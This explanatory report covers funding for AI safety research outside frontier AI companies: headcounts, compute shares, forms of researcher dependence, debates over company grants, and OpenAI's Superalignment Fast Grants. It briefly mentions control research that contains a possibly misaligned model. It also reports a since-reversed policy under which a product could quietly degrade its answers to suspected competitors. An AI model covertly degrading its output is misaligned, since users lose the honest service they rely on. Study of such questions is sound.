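# Philanthropic, company and government funding of AI safety research outside the frontier AI companies

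## What lab concentration means and who works outside the companies

AI safety research is work on preventing severe harm from AI systems. Some of it happens inside frontier AI companies, also called labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The rest happens at nonprofits, universities, government institutes and small firms, where researchers are funded by philanthropic grants, company programs and public money. These sources differ in who chooses the projects and in how much of the money comes, directly or indirectly, from the companies. Both differences matter because part of an outside researcher's job is to say when a company is wrong. Funding that keeps these researchers at work and free to choose their own questions and contradict the companies helps counterbalance the companies' influence.

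The best-known labs are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers these three and Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The nine differ greatly as employers of safety researchers. For example, the index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. One of the index's 37 indicators is how much a company supports external safety research.

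Safety research covers several kinds of work. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue the goals its developers intended, and interpretability researchers study its internal computations to learn how it arrives at an answer. Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. AI control researchers design monitoring that would contain a model even if it were misaligned. Other researchers protect models against misuse, and a small group works on theory, such as agent foundations. Evaluators can do almost nothing without access to a frontier model, while theorists can do a lot without it.

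### How many people work where

The most detailed public headcount is in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025), a post on two online forums where much of the field talks. McAleese found organizations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, Google's automated research tool. He then looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he called an "intuitive guess" at its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs; two half-time researchers make one). His total for September 2025 is 604 FTEs in technical safety research at 67 active organizations. An earlier version of the post gave 620 at 68 because it listed one organization twice. His estimate for 2022 was about 300.

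The table below roughly groups McAleese's entries by type of employer, which he did not do himself. A few entries could go in more than one row.

| Employer | FTEs | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | 90 | 15% | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5 |
| Universities | 131 | 22% | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15 |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute 50 |
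| Nonprofits, startups and independent researchers | 332 | 55% | METR 31, Apart Research 30, Goodfire 29 |

The largest employer on McAleese's list is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, with 50 people, compared with Anthropic's 40. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own, has about as many people on the list as Google DeepMind. The employers outside the frontier companies include a business, the interpretability startup Goodfire. McAleese also counted about 500 people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. He gave OpenAI and DeepMind only 10 each and left out Anthropic, but promised to add it after a reader complained.

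Readers raised many objections, some implying that McAleese's count was too high and others that it was too low. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center at Berkeley, said that McAleese had counted only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, which leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who do the same work under another label. The commenter put his own center at 18 technical full-time equivalents (FTEs), while the table lists 10. McAleese accepted that he was using the number of people at self-described AI safety organizations as a proxy for the number of people doing AI safety work.

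The company figures also look low. On the post's other copy, one reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another was surprised by how small the DeepMind and Anthropic figures were. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, partly by reading the companies' research agendas, and that he might have underestimated companies growing so fast. His count excludes staff who work on safety only some of the time. A third reader noticed that his figures for past years rose with each revision and inferred that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. McAleese attributed part of the rise to his new model, which gives each organization its present size in every year since its founding and so inflates the early years.

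The newer figures, for 2026, cover only the companies and are much larger. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), from live coverage of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, reports testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee. His figure of 200 is more than 13 times McAleese's 15. Hiring may explain some of the gap, but most of it surely comes from how safety work is defined. Kolter's list included people who build guardrails, the team that writes the specification of how models should behave, and investigation teams.

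According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), Olson roughly estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent. The count does not define "safety" and combines xAI's two or three people with OpenAI's 200, according to the summary.

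If Olson's figure replaces McAleese's for the companies she covered, and the rest of his table stays the same, the companies' share rises from 15 percent to about 42 percent. If he instead counted the companies correctly but missed half of the outside researchers, the share falls to 8 percent. Neither comparison is fair, since each loosens the definition on one side only, but they give some idea of the range. Most safety researchers probably work outside the frontier companies, but the exact share is unknown, and any estimate quickly becomes outdated. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing for a stock market listing.

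### Concentration of what?

People who worry about lab concentration mean that safety researchers, compute, model access and influence are gathered in a few frontier AI companies. These can be concentrated to different degrees, so anyone who says safety research is "concentrated in the labs" needs to specify which they mean. The claim can be weak for researchers but strong for compute.

Headcounts leave out a lot even about the people they count. McAleese's table lists 5 FTEs for Meta's safety team and 5 for a student group at Harvard. It also counts 20 at MATS, a program that trains newcomers to the field. A senior researcher with a team and a budget counts the same as someone in a first research job, so the table doesn't show how senior people are divided between the companies and everyone else.

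*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that must divide its compute, the processing power used to train and test models, among capability research, safety research and paying customers, so any compute given to safety comes out of one of the other two. Anthropic has said that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company called the number conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Gan points to the same difficulty in separating the two, since legitimate safety research can also make models more capable.

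Six percent may reflect a low priority, but it is still a large amount of computing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If half of that paid for research, and if the July week was typical, safety work used about $270 million of computing in six months, or some $440,000 for each of the 604 researchers in McAleese's count. The half is an assumption. Gan estimates that at one frontier lab, 73 percent or more of compute spending does not serve paying customers. But a different share would probably not change the order of magnitude. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) argues that universities and nonprofits outside the large companies too often lack the computing resources to pursue new AI work at all.

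Outsiders know the 6 percent figure only because Anthropic chose to release it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give embedded outside evaluators access to internal data, which would let them check such numbers. The Indian Express noted in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose what the company spends on safety research. The prospectus described safety research as competing with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

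A company can withdraw the resources it allots to safety. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superhuman AI over the next four years. It later dissolved its superalignment team, and Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of that research.

The models are the most concentrated of all. Industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and outsiders study the closed ones on terms the owners set. The companies also hold the records of how people use their products. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a set of interviews with safety and ethics researchers, ranks this advantage alongside the companies' hold on research talent. Public funding has long been small compared with company spending. In 2021, the US government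 gave $1.5 billion to all non-defense academic AI research, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone.

Influence is harder to measure, but some of it comes from seeing new developments first. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about AI systems that take over AI research. Every participant from a frontier company said their company regularly discussed the idea internally, and some described watching earlier objections turn out false from one model generation to the next. Participants described skepticism as part of academic culture. Another explanation from the interviews is that people who already believe in rapid progress leave academia for the labs. Either way, the people with the most recent evidence about what models can do mostly work at the companies.

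Safety researchers who work inside a company may still have little influence there. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that people there who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence were "being increasingly marginalized". This is one person's account, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Researchers outside the companies also have some influence. Three of the seven experts who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute (Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Sharon Li) lead research groups that appear in McAleese's table.

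### Four kinds of dependence

Researchers who don't work for a company can still depend on it in four ways, and a program that removes one kind of dependence may do nothing about the others.

Agenda dependence is reliance on a company to decide which questions are worth studying. A doctoral student who gives up her own idea to work on a topic from a lab's list of open problems is dependent in this way, even if the lab never pays her. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that corporate research favors work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, over problems that appear in use, such as bias. If outsiders take their questions from the companies, their research will favor the same work.

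Financial dependence means relying on a company, or on wealth held in its shares, for income. A nonprofit that has never dealt with any lab therefore counts as financially dependent if its main donor made a fortune as an early investor in one.

Career dependence is reliance on a company as the likely next employer. For example, a fellow might find a flaw in a model six months before applying for a job with the team that built it. Industry has a strong pull on AI researchers in general. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* reports that the share of new AI PhDs taking industry jobs rose from 41 percent in 2011 to 71 percent in 2022. Those figures cover every kind of firm, so they don't directly measure how strongly a handful of labs attract safety researchers.

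Access dependence means relying on a company for models, internal data or compute. For example, an evaluation group cannot repeat last year's experiment if the developer has withdrawn the model.

Funding comes in a few standard forms. A grant is money that the recipient does not repay, given for a stated project or for an organization's general costs. A fellowship pays a person for a fixed term, and in a mentored fellowship the sponsor's staff supervise the work. A request for proposals is a public call in which a funder describes the research it wants and invites people to compete for the money. API credits are prepaid use of a company's models through its programming interface, which lets outside software send a model questions and receive answers.

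The form of funding affects the kind of dependence it creates. A researcher with an unrestricted company grant may set her own agenda but still depend on the company for income. A foundation with no ties to any lab can impose its own agenda by publishing a very narrow request for proposals. API credits let a poorly funded university group run experiments it could not otherwise afford, but only on the issuing company's models.

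## Three views of company money for outside research

People who study or fund AI safety disagree about what happens when a frontier AI company pays outside researchers. Some think the money brings in people and ideas that the companies lack. Others think it turns outsiders into an extension of the company, even when everyone means well. Still others conclude that only money from elsewhere can support researchers who contradict the companies. Many of these people have a stake in the answer because they hand out research money or are trying to raise it.

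### More people and more ideas

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes the fullest case for company money. OpenAI published it in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI argues that its researchers are well placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". The fund's topics include computational complexity, game theory and cognitive science, and in most of these owning a large model gives a company little advantage over a university.

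OpenAI also wants outside work to be "uncorrelated". Nobody knows yet which alignment methods will keep working as models become more capable, and if the dominant ones fail, research that builds on them will fail too. Suppose five research programs each have a 20 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵) if their outcomes are independent, but only 20 percent if all five rely on the same assumption and succeed or fail together.

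By this reasoning, company money does the most good when it funds projects the company would not have thought of, so the choice of who picks them matters greatly. OpenAI says its grant did not influence the fund's selection process and only let the fund support more of the projects that had already passed review.

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* gives a reason to doubt that companies and universities will divide the work so neatly. Basic and applied research overlap more in AI than in most technologies. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, came out of basic research at Google Brain in 2017, and companies built it into their models almost immediately. If basic research can become a product that fast, companies have reason to do it themselves. This doesn't refute OpenAI's argument, which only requires outsiders to be better at some things, but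 there may be fewer of those things than the company suggests.

Anthropic gave different reasons when it announced its fellowship for outside researchers in 2024. It wrote that many talented researchers and engineers were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into the field, and that the field needed a broader pool of people. It invited newcomers to apply, saying that diverse perspectives were important for developing safe AI. It had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and had learned from such work that supporting newcomers could "speed up progress towards our AI safety priorities". Anthropic's mentors would lead the fellowship projects.

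OpenAI hopes outside research will produce ideas it wouldn't have had, while Anthropic mostly hopes to get more people working on priorities it already has. Both could be said to widen the field, though a field can double its number of researchers and still test the same few assumptions. Anthropic's approach makes most sense if its priorities are roughly right and the main shortage is of people to pursue them.

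### Those who create the risk should pay

Another argument for company money is that AI developers should help pay for the risks they create, whatever they hope to gain from funding research. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues that AI developers collect private rewards while society bears the risks. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality, and a common remedy is to make those who cause it pay. Arbel would do this by redesigning research tax credits to reward safety research, and by penalizing companies that break the rules and redistributing the proceeds. On this reasoning, a company that pays for safety research is covering part of a cost it has imposed on everyone else, and a researcher who takes the money owes the company no favors.

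The companies have come close to accepting the premise. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) says a new AI Safety Fund was created because industry had rapidly advanced what AI could do, which required new academic research into safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists promised the initial funding. Some researchers wanted far more. In a paper from the same month, reported by Insurance Journal (2023), three Turing Award winners, a Nobel laureate and more than a dozen leading AI academics asked companies and governments to devote at least a third of their AI research and development funding to safety and ethical use.

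The most concrete version comes from Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They compare two cases in which industry paid for its own inspections. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers, which grew into the German inspection system known as TÜV. In the second case, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie attribute the failure at Enron to the auditor's dependence on its client.

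Koivula and Tlaie therefore propose that each leading company pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. For companies that invest between $19 billion and $100 billion, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million each. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, rotate those who work with a single company, and give them a protected way to report interference.

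The proposal depends on who runs the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, and cite as a precedent the Meridian Institute, which originally ran the companies' AI Safety Fund. But Meridian announced in June 2025, a month before their article appeared, that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, says on its *AI Safety Fund* page that it has managed the money directly since then.

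Other proposals separate who pays from who chooses in different ways. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes Gillian Hadfield's idea of "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and developers must pay for their oversight. *Reducing profit motivations in AI development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that taxes on AI companies could directly fund nonprofit safety research. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a working example outside AI. It has both industry and government sponsors, and researchers compete for its money. It aims to be open about its results, data and methods, and it does not advocate policies.

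The polluter-pays argument is strong, but it only shows who should pay. It supports a tax, or a fund the companies can't control, at least as well as it supports a fellowship in which company staff choose the fellows and lead their projects.

### Company money extends the company

The opposing argument comes from the literature on corporate capture, where an industry gains influence over the people meant to study or regulate it. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Meredith Whittaker (2021) argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and compute held by a few large technology companies, and much less from scientific breakthroughs. Anyone who wants to study modern AI therefore depends on those companies, which gives them influence over what the public learns about the technology and the business behind it. Whittaker, a former Google employee who now heads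 the Signal Foundation, compares this with the Cold War, when the US military's dominance of research shaped what academics studied and led to punishment for those who dissented. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* cites her essay and adds that the companies' strong presence at leading machine learning conferences has entrenched their influence over the direction of research.

Whittaker was writing about technology companies and universities in general. Applied to safety grants, the argument has several steps, none of which requires anyone at the company to give an order or falsify a result.

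A sponsor's influence begins with the choice of questions. Its staff can most easily judge proposals that resemble their own work, and they like problems that can be advanced within the term of a grant. For example, the companies' AI Safety Fund announced in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* that it would pay only for research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art models. There are sensible reasons for such a rule, but it excludes most theoretical work.

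Choosing the researchers can have a similar effect. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) use the term "industrial selection" for a company that funds those scientists in a diverse group whose views and methods suit it, and then does not interfere with their work. Drug companies once did this in heart research, funding only scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs against irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Many of those scientists became prominent because of the funding, and the field moved toward the sponsors' preferred answer even though each scientist may have been honest.

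Sponsors can also pay for true findings that draw attention away from themselves. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of Coca-Cola, which funds research linking obesity to a lack of exercise. In a hypothetical AI case, a company might sponsor studies of how criminals misuse its models but never one of how it decides to release them. Most of Bak-Coleman and colleagues' evidence comes from social media, tobacco, drugs and soft drinks, so they identify a mechanism to look for in AI safety research but don't establish that it operates there.

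Recipients also anticipate what the sponsor will renew. A researcher who suspects she would lose her next grant over a critical project can study something else, and no outsider will notice. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the most careful statement of this worry by a writer on AI safety. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers; Moloch is a common name in these circles for a bad outcome that nobody intended.) The post argues that a community that funds what it believes in becomes captured once the funding weakens the recipient's capacity to produce findings that threaten the funder, whether or not the recipient currently has any. If a drug company pays for the institute that evaluates its drugs, there is a problem even when the drugs are good and the researchers are honest.

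This definition makes a claim of capture very hard to refute, because an organization that praises its sponsor for good reasons looks the same as one that couldn't have done otherwise. It is still probably the right definition, since people want researchers to be independent mostly for cases where the findings are bad.

Critics then become colleagues of the company's staff, sharing an office or a mentor with them, writing papers with them and hearing their side of every dispute. In passages that the sociologist Antonio Casilli shared on a mailing list, Whittaker writes of a "politics of collegial proximity" that blurs the line between academic and industry workers and makes capture uncomfortable to discuss. The Moloch post describes Anthropic employees whose idea of AI safety slowly comes to match the company's because their colleagues, their friends and the organizations they fund all repeat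 it, a change that "feels like learning" to the employees themselves.

Some of the agreement surely comes from learning, since people who work alongside a lab see evidence that others don't and may change their minds because it is good. The author concedes that the two are hard to tell apart. A commenter on the post added that much of the agreement may exist before anyone is hired, because the people who apply already believe in Anthropic's approach.

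Finally, the sponsor gains in reputation. Whittaker accuses technology companies of "funding and elevating their weakest critics", and of preferring remedies that treat discrimination as a problem of buggy code, which she says make "great PR". Bak-Coleman and colleagues call such arrangements "performative collaboration" and cite a study in which Meta worked with academics. The two academic leaders already had ties to Meta, which had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called it "independence by permission". In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, a paper about a leading conference on fairness in AI, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) urge researchers to break what they call a manufactured consensus and to welcome open conflict.

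The writers who apply this argument to AI safety worry mainly about Anthropic. The Moloch post is about donations from the company's founders and employees, who have become rich and want to give to AI safety. Some of that money will go to organizations that evaluate Anthropic. The author expects these donors to favor evaluations and alignment research that the company can use over groups that think it should slow down or stop. Employees can disagree with one another, and the author admits that some may fund the company's critics. But they share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest, which the author thinks will make their choices similar enough to shape the field.

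The post makes predictions, which is unusual in this debate. The author predicts that within five years Anthropic wealth will supply more than 40 percent of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and that organizations that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the rest. The author will have been wrong if more than half of the money comes from outside the industry and researchers' findings lead to binding constraints on Anthropic. The author acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect. An organization can grow slowly for many reasons, and the post doesn't give the current share of funding that comes from Anthropic wealth.

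*Have we already lost?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and claims that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and that the AI safety community "does not really have an independent existence outside of Anthropic". The post gives no numbers, and its claim about talent is hard to reconcile with McAleese's count, in which Anthropic had 40 of 604 technical researchers, unless skill is distributed extremely unevenly. One commenter called the claim an exaggeration and pointed to the many other organizations. Another thought it false for governance and policy but plausible for technical work, because many worrying behaviors don't appear in small models and outsiders can't tell whether a lab has already made the same discovery without publishing it.

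People can accept most of the capture argument without wanting researchers to refuse company money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose completely separating industry from academia, because collaborations give academics data they could not otherwise get. Instead, they want journals to enforce disclosure of company ties and require independent ethical review of company experiments.

### Only money from elsewhere is a counterweight

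Some funders conclude that outside researchers need money from sources with no connection to the labs. *A qualitative case for LTFF* (2024) uses this argument to support the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker that funds early-career researchers outside the major labs. Its author, who works for the fund, calls the labs' spending on safety "great in some ways" but thinks it discourages dissent, partly because people who want a job at a company become less inclined to criticize it. The author concludes that someone has to pay for technical research outside the labs as a check on them.

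ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* adds that the labs have a financial incentive to prefer safety measures that help their business and to overestimate how well they can manage the risks. It also argues that they favor research that suits their strengths, such as work on large current models, and neglect theory and small-model experiments. Both funds were asking for donations, and their texts contain nearly the same sentence about dissent from "lab orthodoxy", so they hardly count as two separate opinions. One of the ARM Fund's reasons is also outdated. Soon after the companies announced their joint fund in 2023, it said that major labs did not focus on training newcomers, but Anthropic began to do so a year later.

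Independent money could go to universities or come from governments. A policy manager at a nonprofit told the interviewers for *Studying People to Study AI* that the nonprofit pays for student fellowships at universities because it believes universities offer ethical oversight and neutrality for research on people. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes state-funded firms that would only build safeguards, on the grounds that much of today's safety work happens inside the organizations racing to build the technology.

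However, funding from other sources has weaknesses too. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) notes that the US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years, and that Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. It also argues that industry-funded bodies last longer only by drifting toward consensus. It calls for a new organization to study companies' incentives and whether their safety policies constrain them. This organization would not need access to any model, so it would not have to depend on companies for access.

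In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, a July 2026 essay, Andy Konwinski argues that safety comes from correcting errors, which requires many people who can examine the technology and challenge its makers. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that this makes it tempting to let a few companies control it. To show why outside challenge matters, he cites a policy under which Anthropic could quietly worsen its product's answers when a customer seemed to be using them to train a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make.

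Konwinski proposes a "research commons", a shared institution that would give researchers from many places frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. Governments and philanthropists would pay for it, and companies could contribute. So he accepts company money, but wants it to go to an institution that no single company controls. He admits that the commons could not match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that having less money would lead its researchers to approaches the labs overlook. He gives no budget and does not explain why a company would hand its best models to an institution it can't control.

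Konwinski, like OpenAI, has commercial interests in the outcome, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. He co-founded Databricks, which sells data and AI software; Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine; and Laude Ventures, a venture fund that backs researchers who start companies. Businesses like these could profit from wider access to frontier AI, and he writes in his essay that the path from discovery to entrepreneurship should stay open.

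A single large philanthropist can also concentrate a field, which weakens the case for relying on philanthropy. The best evidence comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which advises its main partner, Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures provide a "concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety, and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. It says, for example, that it was slow to see that more capable AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was still catching up in 2025. It also says that some conservative policy groups could do useful work but may not suit Good Ventures.

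Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors, so it had a reason to stress the gaps. But admitting a serious mistake was unlikely to make it look good, and its point holds whatever its motives. OpenAI's reasoning about uncorrelated research applies to philanthropists too. If one foundation misjudges a research direction, everyone who relies on it may neglect that direction at once. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees therefore want only a minority of their money to come from any single source.

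### Five disputed questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much research to give up for independence, but much of it depends on facts that people can check.

1. Who selects the projects and the people? OpenAI's case for uncorrelated work needs selectors who will pick projects a lab would not. If company staff choose both the questions and the researchers, Anthropic's hope for more hands may still come true, but OpenAI's hope for different ideas probably won't.

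2. Where do people go when the money ends? A fellowship that trains newcomers who then spread across nonprofits, universities and government has widened the field. If most of them join the sponsor, it looks more like recruitment. Even then you would need to know the counterfactual, meaning what they would have done without the fellowship.

3. Where does the money originate? Because financial dependence can run through a donor's shares, the case for money from elsewhere is only as good as the supply of money that really does come from elsewhere.

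4. Who controls access to models, internal data and compute? An independent grant does not end access dependence, so a researcher who has one may still need a company's permission to do the work.

5. Do findings change? Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that researchers with industry money in medicine, tobacco and soft drinks have tended to reach conclusions that suited their sponsors. Capture would be a serious problem if the same were true in AI safety. But a comparison of published findings would miss the study that a researcher never proposed because she was thinking about her next grant.

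## Who chooses the research when a company awards the grants

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants are a well-documented case of a frontier AI company itself choosing which outside safety projects to fund. OpenAI launched the $10 million program in December 2023 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The program took its name from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

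OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. Applications closed on February 18, 2024, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks. Projects could run for one to two years, according to the University of Technology Sydney.

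OpenAI asked recipients only for a brief email every quarter and expected them to make their results public at the end. It preferred to pay the fellows' compute money to the students rather than their universities, so the students could decide how to use it. It also planned to invite recipients to a shared Slack workspace and to office hours with its researchers, which could have influenced their work. But most of the company's influence would have come earlier, through the choice of which proposals to fund.

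### Fifty proposals out of 2,700

OpenAI's announcement names no selection panel. It credits 18 contributors, including the two heads of the Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and one of its researchers, Collin Burns. Another contributor, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote in *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023) that he was excited to have "made this happen" and thanked Schmidt for his support. The team probably chose the recipients, perhaps with help from others at OpenAI. It is unclear whether Schmidt had a say.

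The selectors had a lot of power because they rejected almost everyone. According to the University of Virginia, OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or 1.9 percent. If every applicant had asked for the minimum of $100,000, the requests would have totaled $270 million, 27 times the available money. With so few grants, the selectors' preferences could easily determine which kinds of research got any money, whereas they would matter less if OpenAI could fund half of the good proposals.

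If OpenAI kept to its four-week schedule, it also had to review almost 100 proposals a day. It advised applicants to be concrete and concise, and to explain why their work mattered for aligning artificial general intelligence. This advice probably favored ideas that the team already understood over unfamiliar ones that took longer to explain. The 2,650 rejected proposals would be the best evidence of the selectors' preferences, but funders rarely publish the proposals they reject.

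### Who received the money

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, paid for a large part of the program. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to its tax filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. The grant database Kindora reproduces the full list of recipients in *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*. Kindora dates these grants to 2025, but they add up to exactly the total in the 2024 filing.

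Fourteen entries are superalignment research grants, worth $4.93 million in total. The University of California, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon University received $950,000 each, together 39 percent of the total. Stanford received $524,000, Harvard $518,000, Princeton $420,000 and the nonprofit EleutherAI $250,000. The other eight grants, ranging from $102,000 to $230,000, went to the Toyota Technological Institute in Chicago, Cornell, Washington University in St. Louis, and the universities of Virginia, Texas at Austin, Pennsylvania and Michigan, with Michigan listed twice.

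About half of the $10 million is therefore missing from the list. The filing reports no grants above $5,000 to individuals or foreign organizations in 2024. So any fellowship money paid directly to students that year, and any payment to the University of Oxford, which also won a grant, must have come from another source, possibly OpenAI's operating company or Schmidt.

Schmidt may have paid for the rest. The nonprofit received $5.02 million in contributions in 2023, compared with $1,611 the year before and $4,433 the year after, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. The size and timing would fit such a gift, though ProPublica's summary doesn't name the donor. If this guess is right, a philanthropist paid for roughly half of the program while a company's staff chose the projects. In the Alignment Project, by contrast, OpenAI contributes money to a fund that a government institute runs.

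### How closely the grants followed the team's agenda

OpenAI said it was particularly interested in three research directions. The first was weak-to-strong generalization, the study of what a strong model learns when its supervisor is less capable than it is, as humans would be when supervising superhuman AI. The second was interpretability, including whether knowledge of a model's internals could be used to build a lie detector for AI. The third was scalable oversight, which would use AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems on complex tasks. OpenAI also welcomed work on honesty, resistance to adversarial attacks, evaluations, and whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer, and said the list was not exhaustive.

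The list for outsiders was close to the team's own agenda. In 2023, the team expected to rely heavily on scalable oversight to align the first AI systems that could themselves do alignment research. It planned to combine this with automated interpretability, adversarial training and testing, and research on how models generalize from easy problems to hard ones. All of these have close counterparts on the list.

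The link was closest for weak-to-strong generalization. The team published its first paper on the subject in the month it launched the grants. OpenAI's post about the paper, reproduced in AI Singapore's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), presented the grants and some free code as ways to "kickstart more research in this area". Burns (2023) previewed the paper in a talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and mentioned more than $2 million in prizes, which OpenAI then moved into the grants program.

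OpenAI also described problems that others could work on. In its team's experiments, a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The real problem could be harder than these experiments suggest, because imitating human errors may be easier for future models than imitating weak models' errors is for today's strong models. OpenAI invited outsiders to improve its method, including by finding faults in it. Such research can be useful and even critical of the method, but the company still chose the method being studied.

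OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* also made a broader assumption, that alignment is "a solvable machine learning problem". Someone who thought that alignment first needs new mathematics, or that nobody should build superhuman AI until alignment is solved, would have found it harder to win a grant.

The few projects with public descriptions mostly stayed close to the list. One grant supported the doctoral research of Constantin Venhoff at Oxford, who planned to use interpretability methods to study how language models reason. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), the proposal centered on Venhoff's own research agenda. OpenAI selected him from a large pool of applicants. The "industrial selection" that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe would work this way, though an ordinary science funder does much the same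 thing when it picks a good student.

Yu Meng at the University of Virginia received $200,000 for a somewhat broader project. He planned to study how models can learn from incomplete or inconsistent labels, which is close to weak-to-strong generalization, and whether AI-generated training data works as well as data from people. He also wanted to know how training should change as human knowledge grows, which is further from OpenAI's list but still concerns how to train a model.

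The research furthest from the listed topics was on governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges an OpenAI superalignment grant to one author, identified only by the initials RS. But RS also had support from Stanford, and co-authors had money from philanthropists, government agencies and Google. OpenAI may have funded RS for a different project. The paper shows that a recipient could work on other subjects, but not that the selectors wanted to fund them.

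Two project descriptions and one acknowledgement are weak evidence about 50 awards, but they suggest that the program mostly got more people working on questions the team already cared about. This fits Anthropic's reason for supporting newcomers better than OpenAI's later hope that outsiders would produce "uncorrelated" research.

### Companies and universities study different risks

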